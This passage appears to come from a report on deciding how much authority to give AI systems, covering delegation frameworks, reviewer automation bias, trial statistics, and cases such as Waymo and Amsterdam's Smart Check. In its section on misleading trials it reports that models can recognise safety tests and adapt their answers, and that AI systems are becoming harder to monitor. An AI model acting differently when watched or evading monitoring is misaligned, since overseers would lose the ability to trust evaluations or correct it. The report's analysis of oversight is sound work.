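In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, a paper from ETH Zurich, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) rate company decisions by whether the situation is routine, how severe the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how limited the range of solutions is. They also consider how much of the relevant knowledge the company has written down in a form that an AI system can use. The ratings determine whether a person is in charge, the AI system is in charge, or the two share the decision.

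The first case is a factory that inspects painted car parts. The task is routine, its goal is measurable, the only answers are "accept" and "reject", and mistakes are forgivable. The company has thousands of labelled examples, so the AI system makes the decisions. When a new kind of part arrives, the system still sorts it, but a person checks the results.

Their second case is choosing where to build a new factory, a decision that is rare, expensive to get wrong and open to many solutions. If the company has written down its criteria, they recommend that managers share the decision with an AI system, which would screen locations and challenge the managers' reasoning. They rate the goal as clear and measurable, but this is doubtful because the company must weigh taxes against political risk and the effect on its brand. They also doubt that AI could take over fully, partly because they think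 it lacks logical reasoning and partly because the process depends on subtle social norms. The first reason has become less convincing since they wrote, and the second is likely to hold for longer.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is mainly about AI agents that pass work to one another. It lists eleven characteristics of a task: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task requires) and subjectivity. It gives a rule rather than a matrix. A delegator should hand over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split the task until each part fits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

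| | Bara | Marx and colleagues | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One of four tiers, or no AI | Person, AI system or both in charge | No fixed scale |
| Tasks that are hard to check | A person does them, without AI if the stakes are high | No separate rule | Split them, or use a trusted agent or close oversight |
| Reversibility | Part of consequence | Part of consequences | A separate characteristic |

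The factory site shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. Bara's matrix would bar AI from the task because consequence is high and verifiability is low, as a company may need ten years to learn whether it chose well. Marx and colleagues would have AI screen the locations. Their advice seems better when people can split a decision into parts, because a manager can easily check some of them, such as whether a site has a rail link. A ban would stop AI from steering the choice through its shortlist, but managers could limit that danger by writing their own list first.

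Splitting a decision into parts also has limits. A city can keep splitting the question of a congestion charge, but the questions of what the city centre is for and who should pay will remain. None of the three schemes treats the right to decide as a separate input, so an organisation has to settle who has that right before it uses any of them.

None of the three papers tests whether people who follow its scheme make better decisions. Bara leaves full evaluation to future work, and Marx and colleagues offer only their two cases. But researchers have tested levels of automation directly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that operators in a laboratory control task did best when the machine carried out the actions, but recovered worse when the automation failed. When people and the machine drew up options together,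 they did worse than either did alone. The experiment is too old to show which level suits a benefits office, but it shows that a middle level isn't automatically a safe compromise.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Published schemes rely on ratings such as "medium", which leave unclear how much of one advantage makes up for the lack of another. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation as a bet whose value depends on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth. Alignment is how closely its goals match those of the principal, the person who delegates. Reach is which problems and actions are open to it.

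Their simplest example has two possible states of the world and two options. Suppose a city can station its only spare tow truck at a bridge or a tunnel. A lorry will break down at one of them, and the city thinks the two are equally likely. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so either choice is worth 0 on average.

An AI system has the same goal as the city but better information. If the breakdown is going to happen at the bridge, the system gives that an 80 per cent chance. It expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from the bridge and −0.6 from the tunnel, so it picks the bridge. If the breakdown is going to happen at the tunnel, the system gives that a 90 per cent chance, expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the tunnel, and picks the tunnel. It is right in both cases, so delegation is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, compared with 0 if the city chooses for itself.

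The system in this example is underconfident, because it is never certain but always leans the right way. If it leaned the right way only 85 per cent of the time, delegation would be worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. A system with the opposite goal would use its accuracy to pick the wrong place every time, so delegation would be worth −1. If the city thought there was a chance q that the original system had this goal, delegating to it would be worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. This is above 0 whenever q is below one half, so even serious doubts about alignment needn't rule out delegating a small, repeatable decision.

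When the gain in accuracy is smaller, misalignment can outweigh it. In another of their examples, a box holds −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. On her own, she opens it and averages $2. Bob knows one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he shared Alice's goal and chose for her, she would average $2.33. But Bob values every opened box at either $4 more or $3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, which makes him too eager or too reluctant to open it. When he chooses, Alice averages $1.92, so she should choose for herself even though Bob knows more.

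A delegate's greater reach can still make delegation worthwhile. Suppose Alice has access to only three kinds of box, worth an average of $2, $0 and −$1.67 to open. She leaves the last kind shut, so a random box earns her $0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and goals but also has access to two better kinds, worth $2.50 and $5, so a random box earns him $1.90 on average. Alice would gain by delegating to him even if he charged her $1 each time. But greater reach can also do harm if it brings worse problems or worse options.

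#### Any decision, or one kind of decision

The examples above each concern a single kind of problem. Herrmann and colleagues also consider what it would take to delegate every possible problem to an agent without ever expecting to do worse. If the principal and the agent have the same goals, the answer is a condition called total trust. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect it to be at least t:

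E[X | agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If the principal and agent may have different goals, the condition is even stricter. Once the principal knows what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with how it ranks any two actions, because "every problem" includes problems where the only options are two actions they rank differently.

A bet on rain shows the difference between this and delegating one kind of problem. A ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The agent will forecast either 60 or 40 per cent, and the principal believes that it always rains after a forecast of 60 and never after a forecast of 40. The agent itself treats its forecasts as the correct probabilities.

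| Price of ticket | Principal chooses | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | Buys: average gain $0.20 | Buys on either forecast: $0.20 |
| $0.50 | Indifferent: $0 | Buys only on a forecast of 60: $0.25 |
| $0.90 | Declines: $0 | Declines on either forecast: $0 |

She never does worse by delegating to the agent, whatever the ticket's price, even though they disagree. After a forecast of 60, for example, she would pay $0.90 for a ticket she thinks is certain to win, and the agent would refuse.

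Now suppose someone offers a $0.90 ticket that is valid only on days when the forecast is 60. The principal would buy it, because she expects to gain $0.10 on half of all days, or $0.05 per day on average. The agent would turn it down, so their disagreement, which didn't matter before, now costs her $0.05 per day on average if she delegates this bet.

An organisation can therefore sensibly let a system with somewhat different priorities read number plates or plan bus timetables, without trusting it to handle any problem that arises. The theory is hard to apply, though. It assumes that the principal and the agent both pursue consistent goals, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true of people or AI systems, and nobody has a reliable way to measure alignment. The organisation also has to know which problems will arise, and an agent that deals with the public may meet kinds of problem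 that nobody planned for.

### Writing the limit down

If people trust an AI with only one kind of problem, they have to define where that kind ends. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the actions an agent may take without asking. At the envelope's edge the agent must ask, and beyond it the agent must pass the matter to a person or do nothing.

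An action falls inside the envelope only if it fits the task the person set, rests on evidence the organisation accepts, follows a permitted procedure and is within the agent's authority. In the paper's example, an employee's meeting has moved and an agent has to rebook the flight. The agent must use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. It may hold a new seat and draft a message if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks about an increase close to that limit, and an international flight needs a person's approval.

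Often the agent can only estimate whether the conditions are met, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for actions that could do more harm. Suppose each of the four conditions independently has a 97 per cent chance of being met. The chance that all four are met is then 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent. That may be enough to reserve a seat that the airline will release free of charge. If buying a ticket requires 99 per cent confidence that all four are met, each condition must have about a 99.7 per cent chance.

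An envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. A company may let an agent draft payments and approve payments, but forbid it to approve one it drafted. An agent that can spend $200 without asking can spend $20,000 in a hundred steps unless the total is also limited. Agents may also pass work to other agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts handing limited authority to other agents at a higher level than acting alone within fixed limits.

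For the congestion charge, the council could let a program renew an exemption when the applicant's circumstances haven't changed, and grant a new one when the documents clearly meet a written rule, but require an officer for every refusal. The program can have more freedom to approve than to refuse because a wrong approval costs the city a few dollars a day, whereas a carer who is wrongly refused may lose her job.

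Armesto and Kolb report no experiment to test their proposal, and both are executives of a company that develops related software. They acknowledge that an action can be authorised under a bad policy. Even so, writing an envelope is useful because it forces people to notice what they haven't decided. If the council's officers can't agree on what counts as a change of circumstances, the program shouldn't decide it for them.

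### How well people review AI decisions

The usual compromise is to have a person approve each proposal, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Tier 2 in HAIF. This improves decisions only if the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI system working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI system. The systems in those experiments are now obsolete, so the size of the effect is out of date. The pattern is still a warning, because AI systems are now better than their reviewers at many more tasks.

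An example shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose a system gets 90 cases out of 100 right. A reviewer who would get 80 right alone corrects 4 of the system's 10 errors but overturns 8 of its correct answers. Together they get 86 right, more than the reviewer would alone but fewer than the system would. To improve on this system, a reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of its errors must overturn fewer than 4.4 per cent of its correct answers. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 0.4 per cent.

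Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

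Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians who had taken a course on using AI, all of whom received diagnostic advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those given unaltered advice. The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled, but it was too small, and its rate of errors too unusually high, to show how often this happens.

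Some experts trust AI too little instead. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. Seeing the predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, although it helped in some cases. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct such mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI system, and rarely to both together. Similarly, the judge in Dane County made no fewer mistakes after seeing risk scores.

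Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes them useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. Bara's remedy is to have people regularly do some of the delegated work themselves, which uses up part of the time delegation saves.

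#### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Many laws nevertheless rely on human review. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed program because an official will supervise it, then blame the official when the program fails.

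Green would require an agency to justify using a program for a given decision at all, and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before using the program. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. This is a better test than asking whether a person signs each decision, but it is slow, and an agency that must run an experiment before adopting any program may keep relying on officials whose error rate nobody has measured.

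His criticism applies most strongly to rules that only require a person to be present. The EU's AI Act also tells overseers to guard against relying on a system too much, but the studies of automation bias give little reason to think a warning is enough.

#### When review adds something

A reviewer can add much more when she knows something the system doesn't than when she sees only the same file. An officer who phones a carer may learn that the hospital gave the carer the wrong form. A ward manager may know that two of tomorrow's nurses have never worked in intensive care. Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists the patient's history improved their diagnoses, while the AI system in the experiment saw only the X-ray.

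She also needs a way to check the proposal that doesn't depend on the system's own explanation. For example, a programmer can run a test, and a benefits officer can look up a payment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reading an AI system's long chain of reasoning is tiring and makes errors harder to spot. Bara advises using better tools or delegating less if nobody on the team can verify the work, because a review done only for show doesn't help.

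A reviewer's time limits what review can achieve. An officer who must approve 400 proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the program could reliably pick out the 40 that most needed attention, she would have 12 minutes for each. The program may pick badly, though, so she should also see a random sample of the rest and any case an applicant asks her to review.

Bara suggests that an organisation also test its reviewers by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many they catch. If an officer approves nine out of ten planted errors, her review adds almost nothing to accuracy, and the organisation should change her task or stop counting her as a safeguard. Bara expects such tests to be among the first things teams drop under pressure.

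Some approvals, such as a council's vote on a congestion charge, exercise authority rather than catch errors. Such a vote means little if councillors couldn't have chosen differently, either because they had no chance to see the alternatives or because they couldn't realistically say no.

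## Testing the choice and revising it

Nobody has shown that the published schemes for choosing a level of autonomy lead to better decisions, so an organisation should treat its first choice as a guess and test it. For example, a council that wants a program to decide applications for exemptions from its congestion charge can start by giving the program no authority, then increase it in stages.

### Four stages of a trial

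The first stage is a shadow run, in which the program assesses every application but officers decide them as before, without seeing its answers. A senior officer then settles each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the program. Suppose the program and the officers disagree on 60 of 1,000 applications, and the senior officer sides with the program 35 times and with the officers 25 times. The program's lead of 10 is weak evidence that it is better, because chance alone would produce leads of about √60, or 8, between two equally good judges. If these rates held, the lead would reach two standard errors after about 2,400 applications.

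The senior officer should also read some of the cases on which both agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. A shadow run harms no applicants, but it can't show how people will behave once the program's decisions take effect. Applicants may discover, for instance, that a certain kind of hospital letter is always accepted.

In the second stage, the program acts alone where the city can easily undo the result. It might renew exemptions, because the city can cancel a wrong renewal a month later and lose only a few dollars a day. A daily limit on renewals would keep a faulty update from affecting thousands of cases before anybody noticed. Officers still handle every refusal.

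In the third stage, officers stop reading every decision and audit a random sample. Suppose they check ten decisions a day and raise an alarm if at least two are wrong. A program that is wrong 1 per cent of the time will set off a false alarm about once in 234 working days. If a fault raises the error rate to 20 per cent, officers have a 62 per cent chance of noticing on the first day and an 86 per cent chance by the second. But they would take 29 working days on average to notice a rise from 1 to 3 per cent, so a small audit protects much better against sudden faults than against slow decline.

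The fourth stage is to widen or withdraw the program's authority under a rule that the council wrote before the trial. A program that errs 2 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of processing 150 applications without a mistake. If the council lets the supplier start again after each failure, the chance of at least one error-free run in ten attempts is 39 per cent. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the standard. It should also name who can suspend the program at once and which past decisions officers will then reopen.

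### How much evidence a level needs

If a system fails with probability p on each case, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases, and the time needed to collect them depends on how often the decision comes up.

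| Decision | Assumed frequency | Time to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Time to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes at a large software company | 3,000 a week | Less than a day | 1 week |
| Exemption applications | 10,000 a year | 11 days | 16 weeks |
| Monthly price of the congestion charge | 12 a year | 25 years | 250 years |
| Interest rates | 8 a year | 37.5 years | 375 years |

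The error rate at which review can stop depends on how much a review costs and how much it saves. In the earlier example, a review cost $6 and caught 60 per cent of errors, preventing a $500 loss each time. Review then pays only if the program's error rate is above 6 / (0.6 × 500), or 2 per cent, so the city could justify stopping review after 150 cases without an error. If each error cost $50,000, the threshold would be 1 in 5,000 and the city would need 15,000 such cases.

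Real trials usually include some failures. One failure raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and four raise it to about 9.2/n. Four errors in 500 applications would therefore still keep the upper bound below 2 per cent. A strict test can also reject a good system. A program that fails on average once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate allowed by a standard of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of handling 3,000 cases without a failure.

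The 3/n rule assumes that cases are independent, that the system stays the same and that people recognise failures when they see them. The bound gets weaker when any of these is false:

- Suppose 3,000 applications come from 30 employers, each of which fills in 100 forms in the same way. If errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 cases carry about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 90.
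- If the supplier replaces the program every two months, the city sees about 1,670 applications per version. If it starts counting afresh each time, it can never show a failure rate below about 1 in 550.
- If auditors recognise only 40 per cent of failures, a clean record of 3,000 cases shows a rate below 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000.

For interest rates, the main difficulty is that nobody sees what inflation would have been at a different rate, so people can't reliably count the failures even if they wait the 375 years.

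### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has a far longer record than most AI systems that act without a person's approval. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or worse.

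A difference this large over so many miles is very unlikely to be luck. The record is less informative about rare events. If a certain kind of crash had never happened in 270 million miles, its rate could still be as high as once in 90 million miles.

The comparison also covers only some roads. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

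Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. After incidents in May 2026, it paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

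The ban is consistent with the safety record. An average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a construction closure, where the usual rules of the road suddenly change. California also had good reason to act before anybody was hurt, because near misses are more common than crashes and provide evidence sooner. It withdrew authority for one kind of road while the cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

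A repair has to be tested too, as the second round of incidents shows. If the cars handled 30 construction closures correctly after a software change, this would show only that they fail at fewer than one in ten closures.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. He also pointed out that remote staff can help when a car has trouble. The record therefore reflects the work of both cars and staff, and a company that copied only the cars might not get the same results.

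### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check in a shadow run and a live pilot, then withdrew it. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the form and can refer a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city built Smart Check to take over this first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of applications with errors.

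Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses each stage using results the city supplied. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group of residents. The model failed this test. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

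The developers then reweighted the past cases the model learned from, which removed most of this gap. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that internal tests also showed a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, listed fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff as advantages of the method, although the live pilot was meant to test whether it had them.

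In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city monitored whether the model was unbiased and did better than caseworkers, and it failed both tests. It flagged more people instead of fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

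#### Why the shadow run didn't predict the pilot

More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A gap like this can make more of a model's flags wrong even if the model is just as good at telling faulty applications from sound ones. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of faulty applications and 20 per cent of sound ones. If half of all applications are faulty, 80 per cent of its flags are right, but that share falls to 23 per cent if only 7 per cent of applications are faulty. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the score for flagging an application too low, which would have been easy to fix, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

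Chance may explain part of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The project's manager wanted about a year of further testing and conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. A rule written beforehand should state who has the burden of proof if the results are inconclusive.

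The city may also have been unable to compare the model with the old screening. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced that screening, while the Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed each application at the same time. In either case, a city can make this comparison possible by having caseworkers screen a random share of applications without the model's help. It should also investigate a few applications that neither the caseworkers nor the model flagged, or it will learn the outcomes of only the flagged ones (the problem of selective labels).

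Stopping meant going back to caseworkers, who the city's analysis had found were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The model wasn't better than the caseworkers at finding errors, so the city gave up little by withdrawing it. If it had been clearly better, withdrawing it because of a bias that the caseworkers shared would have been hard to defend. A committee of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the experiment from the start because it affected people's fundamental rights, an objection that would have applied however accurate the model was.

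### Tasks that look alike

A good record on one task may be a poor guide to performance on a similar one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures what coding agents do for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, agents completed an estimated 79 per cent of tasks without human help when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager could easily describe both as software work on AI models and give agents the same autonomy in each.

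The average success rate over both tasks can also change when the agents' performance on each task stays the same. If monitoring makes up 20 per cent of the work, the overall rate is about 36 per cent. If researchers notice that agents are good at monitoring and raise its share to 60 per cent, the overall rate rises to about 57 per cent. In OpenAI's figures, success without help on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assigned.

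A trial should therefore count each kind of task separately, much as the HAIF method rates a system's record on one type of task at a time. This makes trials longer, because ten kinds of task need ten sets of cases, but it also makes extending authority easier. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period. Even if better agents accounted for only part of that rise, a team that still used its March limits in October was probably doing some work it could have handed over.

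### How people extend trust in practice

Most users give an AI system more freedom without running a trial. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve each command or file change, though they could turn these requests off. According to the website jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble.

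AI agents' longest stretches of work without a pause grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jump at each new model. Anthropic concludes, in an account reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. It adds that some users may simply have changed a default setting they disliked.

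This kind of experience is weaker evidence than it seems. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the most experienced users are partly those who had good luck or easy work. Even someone who has seen 750 sessions without a disaster can conclude only that disasters happen in fewer than about 1 session in 250.

Asking people to approve each step is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most requests may be harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment before announcing, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that on most of its subscription plans a program would check commands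 in place of the user.

A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, describes the experiment, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while the checking program stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after more than 50 requests.

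The testers caught six commands that the program missed, so using both would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the program alone. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary work. The decline during a session is still a good reason to ask for approval less often and only for important choices. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, but only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single step.

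### What can mislead a trial

#### Models that suspect a test

A trial predicts a system's later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

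Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of the cases in a trial. On the most pessimistic view, only the other 4 per cent resemble real use. A clean record in 3,000 tests would then be worth no more than a clean record in 120, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40. The evidence is probably stronger than this, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. But a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share could be higher than 96 per cent.

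A shadow run on real applications is harder for the program to recognise as a test than invented cases are, because the program receives the same documents as it would in use. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal a test. The problem concerns general-purpose models much more than number-plate readers, which cannot reason about why they have been given an image.

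Continued monitoring also helps. Developers commonly have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. This is another reason for auditors to check results instead of the program's explanations.

#### New versions and changing conditions

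When a supplier updates a program, the old record covers only the previous version. A city can recover part of its evidence by running the new version on old applications with verified answers. If the new version agrees with those answers in 2,940 of 3,000 cases, officers need to read only the other 60. The check takes hours, while a new live trial would take months, but it can't reveal errors on kinds of application that have appeared since.

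The cases may also change while the program stays the same. If a new hospital opens outside the charging zone, or the council redraws the boundary, a program that handled every common case will start to receive unfamiliar ones. A random sample from the whole year will contain few of these. Auditors can compensate by taking extra cases from any group that has recently grown, then giving those cases less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

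#### Staff who can no longer step in

At the start of a trial, the people who review the program's decisions have usually spent years doing the work themselves. A few years later, some will have left, and their replacements may never have decided an application alone. If the program errs on 2 per cent of applications and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those errors during the trial, 0.8 per cent of applicants receive a wrong decision. If reviewers later catch only 30 per cent, 1.4 per cent of applicants receive a wrong decision, although the program hasn't changed.

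Attention that fades over 50 requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, may return the next morning, and rest or fewer requests can restore it. The fall in detection among Polish doctors after their centres introduced AI suggests that skill can also decline within months, and restoring it takes practice. If each of four officers needs to decide 200 applications a year unaided to stay competent, the city has to keep 800 of its 10,000 applications away from the program. It can also switch the program off for a day each year to see whether the office copes. An organisation that leaves this work out of its budget will overestimate what delegation is worth.

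### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

A Bayesian method starts with a belief about how reliable a system is and revises it after every result, which makes better use of the evidence than a single verdict at the end of a trial. For example, the city could begin as though it had already seen one error in 50 cases. After 450 real cases with three errors, its estimate is 4 in 500, or 0.8 per cent. When a new version of the system arrives, the city might keep only a quarter of this evidence, equivalent to one error in 125 cases. If the next 25 cases contain two errors, the estimate rises to 3 in 150, or 2 per cent. Without the discount it would be only 6 in 525, or 1.1 per cent. If the city's limit is 1.5 per cent, it withdraws the system's authority only because it discounted the old record, and how much to discount is a matter of judgement.

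Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a more elaborate policy. In each period, an AI system supplies a recommendation, a set of probabilities for the hidden state of the world, and a statement of its own confidence. The organisation also has a reference recommendation from a method that it has validated independently. It then acts on a weighted average:

action = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation),

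where α, between 0 and 1, is the authority that the AI system currently has. If the system recommends a congestion charge of $10, the reference method gives $8 and α is 0.25, the city charges $8.50.

The policy first updates the probability of each hidden state. Suppose the city's past beliefs imply a 70 per cent chance that traffic is normal and a 30 per cent chance that something has disrupted it, while the AI system's evidence gives 20 and 80 per cent. Multiplying the two figures for each state gives 0.14 for normal traffic and 0.24 for disruption. Dividing each product by their sum gives new probabilities of about 37 and 63 per cent.

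The policy then calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which combines how uncertain these beliefs are, how sharply they have just moved, and how much harm each state could do. Authority becomes more expensive as this number rises. A simplified version of one period shows how this works. Let G be the expected gain from following the AI system completely instead of the reference, B the charge for Belief-at-Risk, and D the charge for departing completely from the reference. If the gain grows in proportion to α, the organisation maximises

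αG − αB − α²D, which gives α = (G − B) / (2D).

With G = 10, B = 4 and D = 6, the AI system gets a weight of 0.5. If Belief-at-Risk (B) doubles to 8, the weight falls to 0.17, and once B reaches 10, the weight is zero. Dixon's full policy also accounts for operational risk, the cost of intervening, and how today's choice will affect later evidence.

Dixon compared the policy with five simpler rules in simulations, including a fixed weight, a threshold on the AI system's stated confidence, and Bayesian shrinkage, which immediately pulls decisions back towards the reference. Every rule used the same information and beliefs. Dixon's policy did best when the system was fragile, improving or consistently good, but shrinkage did best when it was persistently poor. An organisation that already knows its system is bad therefore gains nothing from the more complicated method, which helps when quality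 is uncertain or may change.

The simulations favour Dixon's policy because he scored every rule by the objective that his policy maximises. He describes the policy's investment performance in a replay of historical financial markets only as competitive. An organisation must also choose how heavily to penalise risk, and a heavy penalty can keep the AI system's weight low however good its record is.

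The method suits decisions that people can average, such as prices. An officer can't grant 30 per cent of an exemption, though the city could let the program decide 30 per cent of the cases. The method also needs a validated reference and a steady supply of results. A council could provide both for a price it sets every month, but it has neither when deciding whether to have a charge at all.

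## What to do with open-ended policy decisions

After a council has handed AI the parts of its congestion charge that AI does well, the council still has to decide whether to have a charge. People disagree about who should make such decisions. Some would always leave them to people, and others would let AI only advise until somebody can verify its values. A third group would hand them to AI, either because they expect AI to become wiser than people or because they expect people to become unable to supervise it.

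### Keeping judgement for people

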